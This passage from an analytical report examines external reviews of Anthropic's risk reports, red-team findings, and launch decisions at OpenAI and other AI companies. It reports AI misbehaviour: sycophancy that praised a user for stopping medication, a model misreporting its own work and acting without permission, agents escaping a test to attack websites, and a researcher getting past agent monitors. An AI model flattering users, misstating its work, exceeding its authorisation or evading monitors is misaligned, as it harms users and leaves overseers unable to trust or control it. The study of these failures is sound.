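That is a reasonable basis for judging the model in May, but it could not have justified releasing the model, because nobody can cite months of uneventful public use before a launch. A company that relied on the same survey for its next model would have the same gap in its argument. In that sense, the review was most useful as a warning about future reports. It doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

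METR's agreement with the conclusion is also more credible because METR was willing to reject the evidence. A reviewer who feared losing access to the company might have approved both.

The clearest effect on the document was two small edits that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore wrote two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that assumed these edits. The edits would resolve one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant issues, all about the reasoning. The effect was at most a change to the plan or document (level 3).

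Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but even a rarely used veto can distort the public record, because companies are most likely to block the harshest reviews. As one safeguard, METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to be able to remove only sensitive information.

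Anthropic has also made corrections outside these reviews. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction appears in Anthropic's published list of changes.

### The August report

Anthropic's second full *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, now also considers how much AI speeds up the company's research, not only whether it can replace the researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Considering speed is closer to what METR had asked for, since research can double in speed without full automation. But Anthropic was already watching for acceleration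 in February, so the change may not be due to METR.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stays at "low", but with less conviction than before. In February, Anthropic called this risk "low" in one passage and "very low" in its summary table. Readers can't tell whether a rating has changed if the company uses two labels for the same judgement. A probability range for each label would help, though the team that wrote the pilot report could not agree on a precise estimate.

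No outside organisation seems to have formally reviewed the August report. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has sections on choosing external reviewers and on their access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic, can request an external review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one, and he thinks it should next time.

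Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review its draft risk argument. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful, but called part of the argument "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely withheld an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them, but said it hadn't had time to address them more fully.

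The speed makes this a promising way to find omissions, but the review is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are safe. The report was partly about whether Claude models can be trusted, and an untrustworthy model might also write a misleading review. The model's own output mentioned this conflict of interest.

The most serious correction in August addressed an omission from the February report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A later search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

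The company admitted that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now says that the risk at that time was low, not very low as it had originally said. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, but even a careful critic of those sections might have missed the problem, because they did not state the false assumption. To find it, someone would have had to list every way people reach the models and check whether the filters covered each one.

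Mowshowitz challenges a different assumption, that Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving badly. In 141,006 runs of a test, models had internet access that the company hadn't intended, and three incidents involved attacks on real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a good objection, and Mowshowitz made it without special access, but also says that many of the claims are hard for an outsider to evaluate. Public commentary therefore can't replace a reviewer who can ask to see the evidence.

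### Reviews at other companies

Between February and March 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies will deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models, studied confidential evidence and wrote its own assessment instead of commenting on each company's argument, which partly solves the problem of companies choosing the framework. METR also had more freedom to publish than in its review of Anthropic's February report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence to release but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reposts METR's announcements.

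Reviewers can also test an assumption directly. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks this would be very hard for current models. A reviewer could not have established either point just by reading Anthropic's description of the monitors.

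METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so outsiders can get access early enough to influence a launch. A developer could give them its draft risk report at the same stage, along with a record of what it intends to do. Anyone trying to show that the review changed a decision (level 4) would need that record.

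## Warnings and launch decisions inside AI companies

Outside reviewers criticised Anthropic's risk arguments after its models went on sale. Employees can object before a launch, when the company can still cancel it, but outsiders rarely find out what happened to those objections. The public evidence consists mainly of interviews, a few launches that became news, and a disputed set of dismissals. OpenAI once cancelled a launch because of poor test results, but there is no clear case of a company cancelling one because an organised challenge overturned an assumption.

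### What happens to a red team's findings

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harms or worked closely with people who did. Most did adversarial testing, playing a "red team" against a "blue team" of defenders, who were often the model's developers. Ren and colleagues describe three ways organisations weaken this work: resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

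Resistance means that managers refuse to make the expensive changes a finding calls for. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software. In one case, testers of a weather prediction system got into its back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI. They also produced fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might attract attention on social media. But the defenders couldn't repair the flaw, which was in the system's architecture, and the managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

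Inertia means that a red team's own methods keep it from finding much. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the defenders have already looked. One manager told a team to skip any attack described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it, though a red team ought to check such assumptions. Experts can also be poor substitutes for users. Psychologists advised the makers of a therapy chatbot, but people were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them the psychologists' standard questionnaires. The makers of the hypothetical symptom checker could make the same mistake by asking doctors how patients describe their symptoms.

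Mediocracy means doing just enough to avoid punishment. A participant from an online retailer said the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it.

These problems limit a red team's effect at different levels. Inertia prevents new concerns (level 1), resistance prevents a known problem from changing the product (level 3), and mediocracy allows only the smallest change that will satisfy a regulator. The testers' low status makes all three problems worse. One government project set six junior red teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. UFMCS had warned against staffing red teams with people the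 organisation could easily spare.

Ren and colleagues studied a small, unusual sample. They recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so people with similar complaints may be overrepresented. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and five were university researchers. Junior testers may not know what managers did with their reports, and the study did not compare participants' accounts with company records. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation. The participants mostly attacked finished systems, so their experience is only indirect evidence of how managers would treat a challenge to a plan.

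The 2025 studies by Jung and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues found similar obstacles, such as investors who override product choices and developers who treat safety templates as paperwork. None of these studies tracked findings from first report to final decision, so they can't show how often companies act on what red teams find. Ren and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of leading AGI experts agreed that laboratories should take precautions such as assessing risks before deployment and using external red teams.

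### Good scores and a bad feeling

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

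OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decided to launch a model update. The update had done well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

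The decision rested on the assumption that an update people like is good for them. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials relied on the same kind of ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. A fairness test of the care-management algorithm would have failed in the same way if it had been based on cost.

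A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good trial can wrongly cancel out a warning. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault. Testers say that a model feels off 60% of the time when it has such a fault and 20% of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, their warning raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. If user trials go well for 90% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones, a good trial brings the probability back down to 10%. But if the fault is flattery, trials may go well just as often for faulty updates as for sound ones. A good trial is then no evidence against the fault, and the probability stays at 25%. At 25%, a delay that would expose the fault is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than four times as much damage as the delay.

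The testers' doubts were authentic dissent because they were sincere, but they were also vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Others in the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on AI, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A key assumptions check might have connected that work with the testers' unease, because staff would have had to ask what must be true for users' approval to show that the update was good for them.

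OpenAI's choice looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a company like OpenAI has hundreds of signals to check before a release, and notes that models often seem slightly odd. Researchers are also used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. OpenAI may have overruled many similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

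After the failure, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of testers' judgements or indirect measurements, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other tests and trials.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.
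- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' judgements was the most important of these, because it would have applied to the April decision. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also asked who had approved the update and what internal reports existed. Without that information, it is hard to know whether whoever approved the update heard the testers' full concerns or only a short summary.

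The testers' warning raised a new concern (level 1) but didn't stop the launch. OpenAI later changed its process (level 3), but in response to the public failure rather than the warning. If the testers had been right but users had never noticed the problem, OpenAI might not have made any of these changes.

### A failed test stops a launch

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes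 using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for launching | Good test scores, approval from trial users | Better at long tasks and writing |
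| Evidence against | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Worse results on honesty and on staying within authorised tasks |
| First decision | Launch | Cancel the launch |
| Effect of the evidence against | Level 1 | Level 4 |

OpenAI had planned a launch, dropped it, and gave the test results as the reason, which is good evidence that the results changed its decision to proceed. The setback was real but limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

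The case doesn't show that challenging assumptions can stop a launch, because nobody had to change OpenAI's mind about what to look for. The company already believed that deception was a problem and had a way to measure it. A better test of red teaming would be a model with good scores that the company held back because someone persuaded it the scores were misleading. The GPT-4o update was in roughly that position, but OpenAI launched it.

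The two kinds of evidence may overlap. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, so people may have had to argue about what the results meant. The press accounts don't say whether the company had set a pass mark beforehand or how close the decision was.

An earlier challenge may also have led to the test that later stopped the model. In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches, and promised to change this. By September 2026 it had a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that models had to pass before internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps a red team has its best chance of changing a launch decision when it turns a doubt into a test months beforehand. But OpenAI also had newer reasons for caution. In July its agents had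 broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company paused much of its model development for two weeks in response, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. OpenAI also announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

OpenAI has acted on some risks without waiting for a model to fail a test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model had critical hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Severe cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's list of dangers to check for before a launch, but sycophancy was not in 2025. An important job for a red team is therefore to get missing dangers added to the list.

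OpenAI's planned erotic chatbot is the closest example of a launch stopped by doubts about an assumption. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, summarising newspaper reports from early 2026, says the company halted the project indefinitely to study how intimate conversations with AI affect people. Employees and investors had worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence. The company lacked hard data on these effects, which seems to have counted against launching. But the account relies partly on unnamed sources and mixes concern about users with concern about the company's mission. Investors may also have had commercial reasons to object. It is also unclear whether OpenAI organised the challenge, so the case is better evidence for internal debate than for red teaming.

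### Three dismissals

People are less likely to raise doubts if they think they could lose their jobs for it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

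The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, particularly when it holds details that could help attackers, but it could enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against its critics. An independent investigator could test for this by comparing the case with how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who had not criticised it.

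The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did may decide that any frank conversation with an evaluator is risky. People with vague doubts, like the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, are probably the easiest to silence because they have little evidence to defend themselves with. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research by Ali and colleagues, who found that raising ethical concerns in AI companies can become a personal liability. It is unknown whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter, and an anonymous survey would be one way to find out.

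Outside reviews of risk reports depend on employees who can speak freely, so a company should agree with the evaluator beforehand on what staff may share. It could also appoint someone to answer questions quickly about doubtful cases. These steps would protect both confidential information and dissenters, because fewer people would have to guess what they may share.

### Do AI companies drift towards disaster?

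Other industries have ignored internal warnings with terrible results. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face the same pressures. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a gradual process in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the violation comes to seem normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and an organisation can become more dangerous even while completing every safety procedure.

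Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For years, engineers had documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued that the seals could fail in the cold. By then, NASA in effect expected people who urged caution to prove that a launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

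Under competitive pressure from Airbus, Boeing created the 737 MAX by modifying an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, and added software called MCAS to compensate for the changed handling. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

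OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, with far more serious consequences. A company should therefore repeat its key assumptions check on the complete product.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such failures, and recent events provide some evidence for and against each of them.

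| Mechanism | Evidence that it affects AI companies | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to launch | Managers in China told testers to let the defenders win | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| False assurance from past success | Companies may treat uneventful launches as proof of safety | OpenAI added protections to GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| Information fails to reach decision-makers | Research on emotional reliance was not part of OpenAI's launch process | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra did reach them |
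| Weak independent oversight | Companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules | METR has reviewed several companies' risks |

The absence of disaster is valid but often weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling this inference "logically invalid". A short run of safe launches, like a small set of test conversations with no failures, can't rule out a substantial risk. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so earlier launches are a poor guide to the next one.

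The bigger weakness is the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but accept that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Many organisations may have had similar pressures and lapses without a disaster, but nobody investigates them as closely, so it is difficult to know what they did differently.

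Evidence on whether OpenAI has become less cautious is mixed. Georgetown Law lists signs of loosening in early 2025, including a press report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing, and two launches that preceded their safety reports. In 2026 the company became stricter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes it pausing some model work while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough, although both were preparing to go public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This counts against the theory that its caution has steadily declined. But organisations often tighten their rules after a frightening incident, and the Hugging Face attack had just taken place. A long period without another such incident would test the theory more rigorously.

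Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the current evidence fits learning as well as drift, and suggest looking at when companies change their safety policies. Companies that are learning should change them after getting new information about risks, while companies that are drifting should loosen them after competitors make progress. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra allow a similar comparison on a smaller scale. The decision to launch the later model is reassuring if it did better on the tests that the earlier one failed, but if its scores were about the same, OpenAI may have lowered its standard.

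The *Challenger* disaster also shows the danger of relying too heavily on measured failures. NASA's engineers had physical evidence that the seals were eroding, but the agency kept flying because it had come to regard the erosion as normal. An AI company could record a little deception in every model and gradually stop treating it as a reason to delay a launch. A fixed limit on deception would help, as long as raising it required approval from someone who doesn't answer to the people trying to launch.

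Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety objections a formal status, so that someone must document them, answer them in writing and pass them to people outside the chain of command responsible for the launch. They also recommend premortems that trace the decisions that could lead to failure. Tracing decisions is useful because people in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments tended to blame imagined failures on things outside their control. In a premortem about flattery, a team should therefore ask which test the company left out and who decided that good ratings were enough, as well as how users might misuse the model.

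### The cases nobody hears about

Companies rarely disclose the warnings they overrode or the launches they cancelled. We know what testers thought of the GPT-4o update because it failed in public and OpenAI explained why. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported its cancellation and the company confirmed it. Companies also have reason to publicise cancellations that make them look careful and to keep quiet about those that would reveal a weakness to competitors.

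Such a record can be misleading even if every published account is true. In an invented example, staff at several companies raise 100 warnings in a year. Managers override 60 of them, and six of those launches go badly enough to become news. Managers act on the other 40, and two of the resulting cancellations become public. Anyone following the news would see eight cases and conclude that companies ignore 75% of warnings, when the true figure is 60%. Every ignored warning in the news would also have been right, although the other 54 launches caused no visible trouble. If companies announced enough of their cancellations, the record would instead make them look more responsive than they are.

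A company could correct much of this by publishing each year how many written objections to launches it received, how many led to a change, and what happened after the launches that went ahead. It could do this without naming products, but it would have to record each objection at the time, because people are likely to forget a tester's vague doubts about an update that turned out well.
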